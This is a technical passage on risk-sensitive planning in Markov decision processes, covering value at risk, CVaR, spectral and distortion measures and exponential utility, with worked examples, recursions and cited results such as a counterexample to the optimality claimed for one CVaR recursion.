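### Service contracts and bank capital

Amazon's 99.9th-percentile rule is a value-at-risk criterion with α = 0.001, since a long response time is a bad outcome. Its engineers explained the rule in a paper on their storage system Dynamo, reproduced in All Things Distributed's *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007). A typical contract between two services requires a response within 300 milliseconds for 99.9% of requests at a peak load of 500 requests per second, which allows one slow response every two seconds.

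The engineers rejected the mean and the median because neither protects customers with long histories, who wait longest on heavily personalised pages because their requests need more processing. They also considered percentiles above 99.9 but decided the improvement would cost too much.

Strict percentiles matter more when services depend on one another. A single page on Amazon's site typically drew on more than 150 services. If 150 services were each independently slow for 1% of requests, 78% of pages would wait for at least one slow response. If each were slow for 0.1% of requests, 14% of pages would.

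Regulators adopted the same idea for banks. Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, note that the 1996 amendment to the Basel Accord, the international agreement on bank capital, used value at risk to set the capital that banks must hold against market losses. A supervisor can check a bank's value-at-risk estimate by counting how often losses exceed it.

Value at risk is monotone and translation invariant, as a planner would want. It also needs no utility function, because any increasing transformation of the total leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Percentiles therefore suit problems in which people can rank outcomes but cannot say how much better one is than another. Gilbert, Weng and Xu proposed an algorithm for such problems in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-Based Markov Decision Processes*.

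### How a percentile misleads

The contract in Amazon's example sets no limit on how slow the slowest 0.1% of responses may be. In general, value at risk does not depend on the size of any loss beyond the percentile. Majumdar and Pavone compare two returns whose worst outcomes are −3 and −10 billion. At α = 0.2, value at risk is −2 for the first and −1.99 for the second. An agent maximising value at risk therefore chooses the second, accepting a one-in-five chance of losing 10 billion for an improvement of 0.01 in value at risk.

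An optimiser will search for such trades. For example, an agent with a sure return of 0 and α = 0.05 can sell an insurance policy that brings in a premium of 1 and costs 1,000 with probability 4%. The sale raises its value at risk from 0 to 1 and lowers its mean return from 0 to −39.

Optimising a percentile can also favour desperate gambles by an agent that has fallen behind. Moldovan and Abbeel warn that this objective can lead to counterintuitive policies, and they give an example in their appendix. In a different, constructed example, a driver on the way to a meeting meets a traffic jam with probability 0.1. In the jam, the driver can wait and arrive late, or overtake on a blind bend, with equal chances of arriving on time and crashing. The return is 0 for arriving on time, −10 for arriving late and −1,000 for a crash.

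| Policy in the jam | On time | Late | Crash | Mean | VaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| Overtake | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | −50 | 0 |

At α = 0.05, the driver overtakes, as does a driver who maximises the probability of arriving on time. At α = 0.1, both policies have a value at risk of 0, and would even if every attempt to overtake ended in a crash. This is because meeting the jam uses up the whole 10% allowance, so nothing that happens afterwards affects the objective. A planner can break this tie by choosing the policy with the higher mean, but that rule does not apply at α = 0.05, where the two policies have different values at risk.

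Gambling when behind is sometimes right. A football team that is one goal down with a minute to play loses little by conceding another, so it can reasonably send its goalkeeper forward. The target-level criterion suits cases like this, where every outcome below the target is about equally bad. The driver's case is different because a crash is far worse than a late arrival.

The third problem is that value at risk can penalise diversification. Suppose two independent ventures each return 10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1 on a full stake. An agent that puts everything into one of them has a value at risk of 10 at α = 0.1. If it splits the stake equally, the return is 10 with probability 0.81, −45 with probability 0.18 and −100 with probability 0.01. Value at risk falls to −45 because the chance of some loss now exceeds 10%, even though a loss of 100 has become much rarer.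 Value at risk therefore violates superadditivity, the fourth of the coherence axioms, though it satisfies the other three. The effect depends on α. At α = 0.05, splitting the stake raises value at risk from −100 to −45.

### Planning with the reward still needed

To maximise the probability of reaching a target, a planner can add to the state the amount $x$ that the agent still needs. Let $W_t(s,x)$ be the best probability of collecting at least $x$ from state $s$ at step $t$. At the end, $W_H(s,x)$ is 1 if $x \le 0$ and 0 otherwise, and for earlier steps

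$$W_t(s,x) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, W_{t+1}\bigl(s',\, x - r(s,a,s')\bigr).$$

Solving this recursion for every starting value of $x$ gives the highest probability of reaching each target. The best value at risk at level $\alpha$ is then the highest target that the agent can reach with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Wu and Lin's method takes this approach.

### Splitting the allowance for bad luck

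Li and colleagues track a different quantity. Their agent remembers its current level, which works like an allowance for bad luck. At the start, it may fall below its threshold with probability α. After each step, the planner divides this allowance among the possible next states, giving more to some and less to others. Let $V_t(s,\alpha)$ be the best value at risk of the reward still to come. Then

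$$V_t(s,\alpha) = \max_a \max_z \min_{s'} \bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s', z_{s'})\,\bigr],$$

where the levels $z_{s'}$ lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy

$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, z_{s'} \le \alpha.$$

After the last step, the value is 0 for any level below 1. A level of 1 means that the planner ignores a state, so the state's value is infinite and doesn't affect the minimum. To find the best division, the algorithm starts with a level of 0 for every next state. It then repeatedly raises the level of whichever state has the lowest value until the allowance runs out.

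Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a gambler who first wins or loses \$50 with equal probability and then chooses between two fair bets, one for \$20 and one for \$100. At α = 0.4, the calculation goes as follows:

1. In the second round, a level below 0.5 makes the \$20 bet the better one, with a value at risk of −20. At a level of 0.5 or more, but below 1, the \$100 bet is better, with a value at risk of 100.
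2. The two levels must average at most 0.4, so at most one of them can reach 0.5.
3. Giving 0.5 to the gambler who has lost and 0.3 to the one who has won leads to thresholds of −50 + 100 = 50 and 50 − 20 = 30. The minimum is 30.
4. Giving 0.5 to the winner instead leaves the loser with −50 − 20 = −70.

The best policy is therefore to bet \$20 after a win and \$100 after a loss. Its final totals are 70, 50, 30 and −150, each with probability one quarter, so its value at risk is 30. Always choosing the \$20 bet gives 70, 30, −30 and −70, with a value at risk of −30. Both policies have a mean of 0, but the one with the higher value at risk can lose \$150, while the other can lose at most \$70.

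Li and colleagues present the change of attitude as an advantage of their model, because a gambler who has lost \$50 and then bets only \$20 is certain to finish with a loss. The driver behaves in the same way, but with more at stake.

The algorithm computes the best achievable value at every percentile level in one pass. Li and colleagues suggest comparing the resulting curve with the percentiles of the policy that has the highest mean. If the two are close, that policy is good enough. A single policy may not achieve the whole curve, because each point may require a different one.

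### Why the division is exact

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that value at risk splits exactly in this way, and corrected a detail in the earlier paper. When a distribution has a gap, its α-percentile can be any number in an interval. For example, if a coin toss pays 0 or 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. Li and colleagues defined their objective as the lower end of the interval, but Hau and colleagues showed that the recursion computes the upper end, which is value at risk. For the lower end, the average of the levels must be strictly below α. The difference can be large. For the protected plan in the running example, at α = 0.01, the lower end is −110 and the upper end is 20.

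The proof follows from the definition in four steps:

1. Value at risk is the highest $z$ for which $P(G < z) \le \alpha$.
2. The probability of falling below $z$ is the average, over next states, of the probability of falling below $z$ from each one.
3. That average is at most α exactly when one can set a cap for each next state so that no state exceeds its cap and the caps average at most α.
4. For given caps, $z$ can be as high as the lowest of the next states' own values at risk. The best $z$ comes from the best choice of caps.

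This covers a fixed policy, but it extends to the search for a policy because the planner maximises over both caps and policies, and two maximisations can be done in either order. Once the caps are fixed, the planner can improve the policy from each next state separately without harming the others. For conditional value at risk, the corresponding division involves a minimisation, and the same recursion can fail to find the best policy.

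Hau and colleagues extended the result to any finite number of steps and showed that there is always an optimal deterministic policy, so randomising brings no gain, unlike under a variance cap. In their construction, any action counts as optimal once the level reaches 1, which confirms what happened to the driver at α = 0.1.

### An application to HIV treatment

Li and colleagues used their method to decide when a patient with HIV should start antiretroviral therapy. Treatment protects the immune system but, in their model, raises the long-term risk of heart disease. The model covers women in the United States aged 20 to 90. Every six months, the patient either starts lifelong treatment or waits. The state consists of her age, her time on treatment and her CD4 count, a measure of immune strength that the model divides into seven bands. The return is the number of years she lives, weighted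 by her quality of life.

At all three percentile levels that Li and colleagues tried (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8), older patients and those with high CD4 counts tended to delay treatment. Patients with a higher level, who accept more risk, tended to start sooner. For example, a cautious 60-year-old with a CD4 count of 200 waits, while a less cautious one starts at once. Li and colleagues also simulated 50,000 lives of a 20-year-old under the policy with the highest mean. They found that the percentile method improved on this policy more at high percentiles than at low ones, so the highest-mean policy already served a cautious patient fairly well in this case.

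The recommended action was unstable near the boundaries between waiting and starting treatment, so the results would be hard to turn into a simple rule for doctors. The study is best read as a demonstration of the method. Since 2015, the World Health Organization has recommended treatment for everyone with HIV, whatever their CD4 count.

### How hard the problem is

Some percentile problems remain hard even with an exact division across next states. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result that computing the distribution of a sum of independent random variables is already NP-hard. To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin for each number in a list of positive integers and add the number to a total if the coin lands heads. The probability of reaching at least $t$ exceeds the probability of reaching at least $t+1$ exactly when some of the numbers add up to $t$. With the list 3, 5, 9, the probabilities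 for targets of 8 and 9 are 5/8 and 4/8, because 3 + 5 = 8. A fast method for computing such probabilities would therefore also solve the subset sum problem quickly.

The agent in this example has no choices to make, so the difficulty is in evaluating the policy. Percentiles are harder to evaluate than variance, which a planner can compute easily for any fixed policy.

As with variance, the argument relies on large numbers. If rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, the method of Li and colleagues finds an exact optimum in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps and the size of the largest reward. In their tests on a simple chain of states, computing time grew quadratically with the number of steps and linearly with the number of states. With arbitrary rewards, the value functions can become exponentially complicated, so Li and colleagues suggest rounding the rewards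 or storing each function at a fixed number of levels, such as 10,000.

### Luck and uncertain models

All of the percentiles so far describe luck in a model whose probabilities are known. A second literature takes percentiles over what the modeller does not know. Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010) belongs to it. There, the transition probabilities or rewards are themselves uncertain, and the planner has a probability distribution over their possible values θ. The aim is to find a policy with the highest $y$ such that

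$$P_\theta\bigl(E[G \mid \theta] \ge y\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The inner expectation averages over luck, so only ignorance about the model contributes to the percentile.

The two criteria can rank policies in opposite ways. Suppose policy A is known to return 10 or 0 with equal probability. Policy B returns the same amount every time, but the planner does not know whether that amount is 6 (80% probability) or 2 (20%). At α = 0.1, the percentile over luck is 0 for A and either 6 or 2 for B, so B is better whichever amount is correct. The percentile over models is 5 for A, because its mean is known, and 2 for B. Someone who will follow the policy once and wants to avoid a return of 0 should choose B. Someone who will follow it thousands of times and worries about having the wrong model has reason to choose A. More data would resolve the uncertainty about B's return but would not reduce the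 randomness of A's.

Confusing the two can also lead to wrong conclusions about computational difficulty. Moldovan and Abbeel describe percentile optimisation in MDPs as NP-hard in general, but the paper they cite for this, by Delage and Mannor in 2007, concerns MDPs with uncertain parameters. The 2010 paper, which they cite for cases that planners can solve efficiently, also concerns uncertain parameters. Neither result establishes how hard it is to optimise a percentile over luck when the model is known. For that problem, the coin-toss argument shows that exact evaluation is hard when rewards are large integers, while the algorithm of Li and colleagues makes optimisation practical when they are small.

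## Averaging the worst outcomes

A percentile marks where the bad outcomes begin but doesn't measure how bad they are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean return over the worst α fraction of runs. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case. People in finance also call it expected shortfall, which can be confused with the expected shortfall below a fixed threshold.

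In the running example at α = 0.1, the worst tenth of the protected plan's runs consists of the 1% that return −110 and another 9% that return 20. Their average is

$$\frac{0.01 \times (-110) + 0.09 \times 20}{0.1} = 7.$$

The unprotected plan returns −100 in exactly a tenth of its runs, so its CVaR is −100, and the protected plan wins easily.

The calculation counts only some of the runs that return 20. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that this matters. A common shortcut averages all returns at or below the value at risk. It gives the same result for continuous distributions, but the protected plan's value at risk is 20, so the shortcut would average every run and give 18.7. The shortcut can also penalise diversification. For the two ventures that each return 10 or −100, with a 10% chance of the loss, the shortcut at α = 0.1 gives −1 for staking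 everything on one venture and about −48 for splitting the stake. The correct values are −100 and −50.5, so CVaR favours splitting.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that turns CVaR into an optimisation over a single number $y$:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_y \Bigl\{\, y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\bigl[\max(y - G,\,0)\bigr] \Bigr\}.$$

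Raising $y$ slightly adds the same amount to the first term and increases the expected shortfall by that amount times $P(G < y)$. The expression therefore rises while $P(G < y)$ is below α, and it peaks at the value at risk. For the protected plan at α = 0.1, the best $y$ is 20. The expected shortfall below 20 is 0.01 × 130 = 1.3, so the expression equals 20 − 1.3/0.1 = 7, as before. It is lower at other values of $y$, such as −11 at $y = 0$ and −173 at $y = 40$.

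The same formula gives the values at other levels:

| Level α | CVaR, protected | CVaR, unprotected | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −110 | −100 | Unprotected |
| 0.05 | −6 | −100 | Protected |
| 0.1 | 7 | −100 | Protected |
| 0.5 | 17.4 | 12 | Protected |
| 0.8 | 18.4 | 22.5 | Unprotected |

The protected plan is better for α between about 0.011 and 0.635, a much wider range than the 0.01 to 0.1 for which it is better under value at risk. When α exceeds 0.1, the unprotected plan's disasters still affect its average but no longer affect its percentile. Below 0.011 the unprotected plan is better, as it must be under any objective that approaches the worst case as α goes to 0.

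CVaR also changes gradually. If the protected plan's chance of disaster rose from 1% to 1.1%, its CVaR at α = 0.1 would fall from 7 to 5.7. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR is continuous in α for every distribution, and that the average of the lowest α share of a sample converges to CVaR as the sample grows. A sample percentile may never converge if the distribution has a gap at the chosen level.

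CVaR never exceeds value at risk at the same level, so it also bounds a probability. A plan with a CVaR of 7 at α = 0.1 returns at least 7 with probability 90% or more. This bound can be very loose, since the protected plan returns 20 with probability 99%.

### Coherence and worst-case reweighting

CVaR is also the lowest mean return that an opponent could produce by changing the probabilities within a limit. If outcome $g_i$ has probability $p_i$, then

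$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_q \sum_i q_i\, g_i, \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha}, \qquad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

At α = 0.1, the opponent can make any outcome up to ten times as likely. It raises the protected plan's chance of disaster from 1% to 10%, which gives a mean return of 0.1 × (−110) + 0.9 × 20 = 7, and it makes the unprotected plan's disaster certain. If a user suspects that the model understates the chance of rare disasters by a factor of up to ten, and is right, the protected plan's lowest possible mean return is therefore 7.

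All four coherence axioms follow from this form. For any fixed $q$, the weighted average is monotone, rises by $c$ when every return rises by $c$, and scales with the return. Taking a minimum preserves these three properties. The fourth axiom concerns the sum of two returns, for which the opponent must choose a single $q$. Choosing a separate $q$ for each return would make the total lower or leave it unchanged, so the value of the sum is at least the sum of the values. This argument works for any set of permitted distributions $q$. Artzner and colleagues showed the converse for finitely many outcomes, that every coherent objective is a worst-case mean over some such set. The objective is the average if the set contains only the true distribution, and the worst case if it contains every distribution.

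Maximizing CVaR avoids the mistakes that came from using value at risk in the previous section. At α = 0.05, selling the insurance policy that costs 1,000 with probability 4% lowers CVaR from 0 to −799. The driver in the traffic jam waits, because waiting has a CVaR of −10 and overtaking has a CVaR of −1,000. CVaR is also monotone, so throwing reward away to reduce spread can never raise it.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends the robust interpretation to sequential problems. The opponent can multiply the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the factors along any run must not exceed 1/α. With α = 0.05 the limit is 20, so the opponent can double the probability of a bad transition four times in a run but not five. The opponent therefore cannot cause the worst outcome at every step, which makes this model of error less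 pessimistic than one that allows a fresh distortion each time.

### Tracking the reward still needed

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula leads to a planning method that Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011. The planner wants the maximum over policies of a maximum over $y$, and it can take the two in either order. For a fixed $y$, the best policy is the one with the smallest expected shortfall below $y$. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, write out the recursion for a fixed number of steps. The planner adds to the state a budget $b$, the amount the agent still needs to reach $y$. Let $L_t(s,b)$ be the smallest achievable expected shortfall. At the end $L_H(s,b) = \max(b,0)$, and before that

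$$L_t(s,b) = \min_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, L_{t+1}\bigl(s',\, b - r(s,a,s')\bigr).$$

The best CVaR from the starting state $s_0$ is then the maximum over $y$ of $y - L_0(s_0,y)/\alpha$. The same table of $L_0$ values can be used for every $\alpha$. The calculation is the same as for maximising the chance of reaching a target, except that the final step records the size of the shortfall, not just whether one occurred.

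At α = 0.4, the best $y$ is −30 for the gambler from the previous section, who wins or loses \$50 and then chooses between fair bets of \$20 and \$100.

1. After a win, the budget is −80. The \$20 bet cannot cause a shortfall. The \$100 bet causes one of 20 half the time, or 10 on average.
2. After a loss, the budget is 20. The \$20 bet leaves a shortfall of 0 or 40, with a mean of 20. The \$100 bet leaves 0 or 120, with a mean of 60.
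3. The gambler therefore bets \$20 either way, with an expected shortfall of 10 and a CVaR of −30 − 10/0.4 = −55.

Value at risk at the same level recommended \$100 after a loss, a policy with a CVaR of −82.5.

In general, an agent that follows this recursion is cautious while its target is in doubt. If it is certain to miss the target, it maximises its expected reward. It never seeks risk for its own sake, because halving a shortfall is worth half as much as removing it. Once it is certain to reach the target, it is indifferent among all actions that preserve that certainty.

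Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, confirm that an optimal policy need not randomise and needs no record of the past beyond the accumulated total. The idea of adding such a total to the state predates CVaR, and *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces it to a 1977 paper on expected utility. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that an agent can ignore the past, including the total, if it only decides when to stop and its reward depends on the state and time at which it stops.

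In problems with no final step, the recursion has a practical defect. It pays no reward along the way, so a value of zero everywhere satisfies it. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, proved that zero is the only bounded solution, which means that a planner starting from an ordinary bounded guess converges to a useless answer. They repaired this by crediting each step with the shortfall it removes:

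$$\max(b,0) - \max(b - r,\,0).$$

An agent that needs 20 and collects 15, then 10, gets credits of 15 and 5. The credits add up to the total reduction in shortfall, so the optimal policy is unchanged, but the new recursion converges from any bounded starting point. Chávez and Li use the same technique for a wider class of objectives.

The computational difficulty of CVaR depends on how rewards accumulate. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) gives polynomial-time algorithms for runs that earn a single payoff on reaching a target state and for long-run average rewards. The problem is NP-hard when there are several kinds of payoff with a CVaR requirement on each. For totals of large, arbitrary integers, CVaR is at least as hard to compute exactly as percentiles, because its values at two neighbouring levels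 determine the percentile between them. Rounding the rewards makes the computation easier, as it does for percentiles.

### A recursion that promises too much

Chow and colleagues proposed a different extra state variable: a risk level that changes during the run. It always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the range of a running total depends on the rewards. Their starting point was an identity by Pflug and Pichler. For a fixed policy,

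$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_z \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, z_{s'} \operatorname{CVaR}_{z_{s'}}(G \mid s'), \qquad \sum_{s'} p(s')\,z_{s'} = \alpha,$$

where each $z_{s'}$ is between 0 and 1. The worst α fraction of all runs contains some fraction $z_{s'}$ of the runs through each next state, and the minimum finds those fractions. Chow and colleagues turned this into a planning method by letting the agent choose the best action for each state and level. They stated that the result was optimal, approximated it on a grid of levels with error bounds, and planned paths through grid worlds with thousands of states. Several later papers adopted the method, and one group applied it to the motion of automated vehicles.

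Hau and colleagues refuted the claim of optimality with a one-decision example. A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α is 0.5. State 2 always returns 10. In state 1, the agent can choose a guaranteed return of 0 or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

With the safe action, the worst half of runs all return 0, so the true CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half contains the 20% of runs that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so the true CVaR is −14. Randomising between the two cannot give a higher CVaR than the safe action, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

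In the recursion, the levels of the two states must add up to 1. The table shows the value the recursion gives for each action at several levels for state 1.

| Level in state 1 | Safe action | Gamble | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The lowest number in each action's column is its true CVaR, which is 0 for the safe action and −14 for the gamble. The recursion first takes the better action at each level and then takes the minimum over levels, which gives 4. No policy achieves this value. A finer grid of levels wouldn't change the result, because 4 is the exact solution of the recursion.

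The error comes from swapping a maximum and a minimum. The real agent commits to a policy, and its worst runs follow from that choice. In the recursion, the opponent fixes the reweighting first and the agent responds, so the agent can choose the gamble exactly when the opponent can no longer exploit it. Moving second never hurts the agent, so the recursion can overestimate the CVaR but never underestimate it, which is a problem for a method meant to promote safety. The recursion can also lead to the wrong policy. At level 0.6 the two actions tie, so an agent that follows the recursion might gamble and end up with a CVaR of −14.

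The identity by Pflug and Pichler still holds for a fixed policy, so planners can use it to evaluate a policy found by other means. The budget method of Bäuerle and Ott involves only maxima over policies and $y$, so the counterexample does not affect it.

### What lies outside the tail

CVaR does not change when outcomes outside the worst α fraction improve. At α = 0.1, a sure return of 0 ties with a plan that returns 1,000 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. An optimiser could therefore choose either plan, although nobody would prefer the first. Because CVaR is monotone, it never ranks the better plan lower, even though it allows such ties.

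Breaking ties by the mean can improve the average outcome without worsening the tail. Mirzanejad and colleagues reproduce results for two CVaR planners by Rigter and colleagues, one of which also seeks a good expected value. In a betting game at α = 0.2, both planners had an average cost of 91.8 in the worst fifth of runs, but the one that also considered the mean averaged 75.3 over all runs, compared with 82.9 for the other. Tie-breaking does not help when a slightly worse tail would allow a large gain elsewhere, because making that trade requires including the mean in the objective itself.

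Choosing α is also difficult. "The average of the worst tenth" is easy to understand, but someone has to justify using a tenth. The Basel Committee's 2019 rules for market risk use the worst 2.5%, a convention that lets supervisors compare banks. A robot's designer has no such convention, and in the running example both a very small and a very large α lead to the unprotected plan. The robust reading offers some guidance if the designer can say by what factor the model may understate the probability of disaster.

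### Learning from rare events

All of these planning methods assume known transition probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn from sampled runs, and with a small α it uses few of them. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the standard approach, a policy gradient. The agent collects a batch of runs, keeps the worst α share and makes the actions in those runs less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below the estimated percentile. With 100 runs and α = 0.05, it learns from only five. If those five have the same return, the update is zero.

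Because the agent ignores its good runs, it can also miss a better policy that it has already tried. Greenberg and colleagues named this problem "blindness to success". In the running example, let α be 0.05 and let the agent choose protection with probability $q$. As long as $q$ is below 5/9, the worst 5% of runs are all disasters, and CVaR is −100 − 2$q$. Choosing protection more often lowers CVaR slightly, because a disaster under the protected plan is rarer but worse. An agent that starts in this range and follows the gradient therefore learns to skip protection entirely, although always choosing it would raise CVaR to −6. More data would not help, because even the exact gradient favors less protection.

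Researchers have tried several remedies, which Luo and Delage review. Greenberg and colleagues sample dangerous situations more often, but this requires some control over the environment. Mead and colleagues cap every return at the percentile and spread the capped total over the steps, so every run contributes. Luo and Delage add a second term to the objective, the average value at risk over all levels below α. This average equals CVaR, so the objective does not change, but value at risk has a recursion that can be used to learn from all the data. In their experiments, the combination learned substantially faster than the plain gradient. Like most researchers working on this problem, they looked for policies that depend only on the current state, although the best policy for CVaR may also need the running total.

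No algorithm can avoid the cost of rare events altogether. Wang and colleagues measure it by regret, the sum over $K$ runs of the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy used. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $S$ states and $A$ actions, they proved that every algorithm faces some problem in which its regret is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\alpha}}.$$

Keeping the average regret per run constant while reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes ten times as many runs. Their algorithm matches this bound, up to logarithmic factors, if returns are continuously distributed with a density bounded away from zero. Without that assumption, their upper bound on regret grows in proportion to 1/α.

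The proof compares machines with almost the same payout distribution. Suppose one machine has a 5% chance of paying nothing, another has a 4% chance, and both otherwise pay 1. At α = 0.05, the first has a CVaR of 0 and the second has a CVaR of 0.2, but telling them apart takes several thousand plays of each.

### Weighting every rank

CVaR gives equal weight to the worst α fraction of outcomes and none to the rest. A spectral risk measure replaces this sharp cutoff with a curve:

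$$\rho_\varphi(G) = \int_0^1 \operatorname{VaR}_u(G)\,\varphi(u)\,du.$$

The spectrum φ of a spectral risk measure assigns a weight to each rank $u$, from the worst outcome at 0 to the best at 1. It is never negative, never increases with $u$, and integrates to 1. Acerbi introduced these measures in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*. The mean has a constant spectrum, while CVaR's is 1/α up to $u$ = α and 0 afterwards. Every spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, so it is coherent. If every rank has a positive weight, improvements anywhere in the distribution count.

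The simplest example gives weight ω to the mean and 1 − ω to CVaR, so the user has to choose ω as well as α. With α = 0.1, the protected plan scores better until ω reaches about 0.94.

Distortion measures are broader still. Sort the outcomes from best to worst as $g_1 \ge \dots \ge g_N$, and let $C_i$ be the probability of getting one of the best $i$, with $C_0 = 0$. A function $w$ that rises from 0 to 1 then gives the value

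$$\rho_w(G) = \sum_{i=1}^N g_i\,\bigl[w(C_i) - w(C_{i-1})\bigr].$$

If $w$ is convex, it gives extra weight to later outcomes, which are worse, and the measure is spectral. If $w$ is concave, it gives extra weight to the best outcomes, so the agent seeks risk and the measure is not coherent. Psychologists use similar curves to describe how people treat probabilities.

For the convex family $w(p) = p^n$, with $n$ a whole number, the value is the expected worst result of $n$ independent runs. For two runs, it is 17.4 with the protected plan and 13.4 with the unprotected one. The protected plan is better for every $n$ from 2 to 255. With more runs, the unprotected plan is better because its disaster is smaller and even the protected plan is very likely to meet its own disaster at least once.

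### Planning with ranked slices

Mirzanejad and colleagues developed a planner that accepts any distortion measure. It summarises each distribution of future returns by $K$ numbers, the average returns in $K$ slices of equal probability. With $K = 2$, for example, these are the averages of the better half and the worse half. The method has four steps:

1. Work backwards from the end. For each action, pool the slices of all possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and add the immediate reward. Sort the pooled values and divide them into $K$ new slices. Choose the action whose slices have the highest weighted score.
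2. Compute the full return distribution of the resulting policy on a fine grid of totals, and score it with the original objective.
3. Change the policy at one state and time, and keep the change if the score from the start improves. Repeat for other states and times.
4. Double $K$ and start again, until the gap between an upper and a lower bound is small enough.

The lower bound is the best score of any policy evaluated so far. The upper bound is the score from step 1 plus an allowance for rounding and for approximating the curve $w$. Mirzanejad and colleagues call a small gap between the bounds a certificate, but they say it is formally one only for the simplified model with $K$ slices.

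They compared the planner with a learning method by Ávila Pires and colleagues on four navigation problems, each a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal. The figures are medians.

| Level α | Solving time (seconds) | Difference in CVaR from the learning method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 724 | −0.6 |
| 0.05 | 1,220 | −4.4 |
| 0.10 | 212 | +7.2 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | +5.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.4 | +9.4 |

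At α = 0.25, the planner took less than 1/200 of the learning method's training time, though it had the advantage of using known transition probabilities. It did worse at the two smallest levels of α, where caution matters most. In an inventory problem at α = 0.02, the average cost of its worst runs was 373.3, compared with 386.5 for the better of Rigter and colleagues' two results, but the certificate was weak, with a gap of 85.5.

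A more serious problem appears in the betting game. The player starts with 5 units and can stake up to 5 units in each of ten rounds. A bet wins the stake with probability 0.7, wins ten times the stake with probability 0.05, and loses it with probability 0.25. The cost is 100 minus the final wealth. At α = 0.2, the planner's policy never bets, so it costs 95 in every run. The reported gap is practically zero, even though Rigter and colleagues' policies have a lower CVaR cost of about 91.8.

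This happens because step 1 scores the future from each state as if the run began there. In the last round, the worst fifth of any bet's outcomes are all losses, so the planner does not bet. The same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the start. A series of bets would do better because wins make up for losses, but step 3 cannot find such a series, since adding any single bet to a policy of never betting lowers the score. A near-zero gap therefore does not prove that a policy is close to optimal for the original objective.

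### An actor-critic for spectral measures

*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) addresses the learning problem with a more general form of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, in which a concave function $h$ of the return takes the role of $y$. For any spectral measure with a bounded spectrum, the planner can choose $h$ and the policy together to maximise the expected value of $h$ plus a term that depends only on $h$. Bäuerle and Glauner used this structure in 2021 to extend the budget method, with a global search for $h$. Moghimi and Ku instead alternate between two steps that need less computation. The first uses an explicit formula to compute the best $h$ for the current return distribution. The second improves the policy for that $h$, using one neural network (the actor) to choose actions and another (the critic) to estimate the return distribution.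 The state includes the reward so far and the accumulated discount factor.

The method was tested on trading an asset whose price tends to return to its long-run mean. With CVaR at α = 0.2 as the objective, one version earned a higher average return than an earlier algorithm that reapplied CVaR at every step, while matching its tail performance. The method can also learn from a fixed set of past data, which suits a wealth manager who has one record of market history and clients with different attitudes to risk.

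Moghimi and Ku proved that their alternating steps never worsen the objective and that its value converges, but not that it converges to the best possible value. In the running example at α = 0.05, a learner that starts with the unprotected plan computes a threshold of −100. At that threshold, the unprotected plan scores −100 and the protected plan −102, so the learner keeps the unprotected plan. Bäuerle and Ott's method searches over all thresholds, so it would try $y = 20$ and find the protected plan, which has a CVaR of −6.

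## Exponential utility and the Chernoff bound

Under variance penalties, percentiles and CVaR, the best action can depend on the reward already collected, so planners have to track a running total or some substitute for it. Exponential utility needs no such record. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace its use in MDPs to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson, which gave risk-sensitive decision processes their name. The agent gives a total return of $x$ the utility

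$$u(x) = -e^{-\beta x}, \qquad \beta > 0.$$

Each further unit of return adds less utility than the one before, and a larger β means more caution. Entropic risk converts the expected utility back into units of reward. It is the sure amount that the agent judges equal to the gamble:

$$U_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\bigl[e^{-\beta G}\bigr].$$

As β approaches 0, entropic risk approaches the mean, and as β grows it approaches the worst case. In the running example it therefore favours the protected plan only for β between about 0.0071 and 0.23.

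| β | Protected | Unprotected | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 18.6 | 25.1 | Unprotected |
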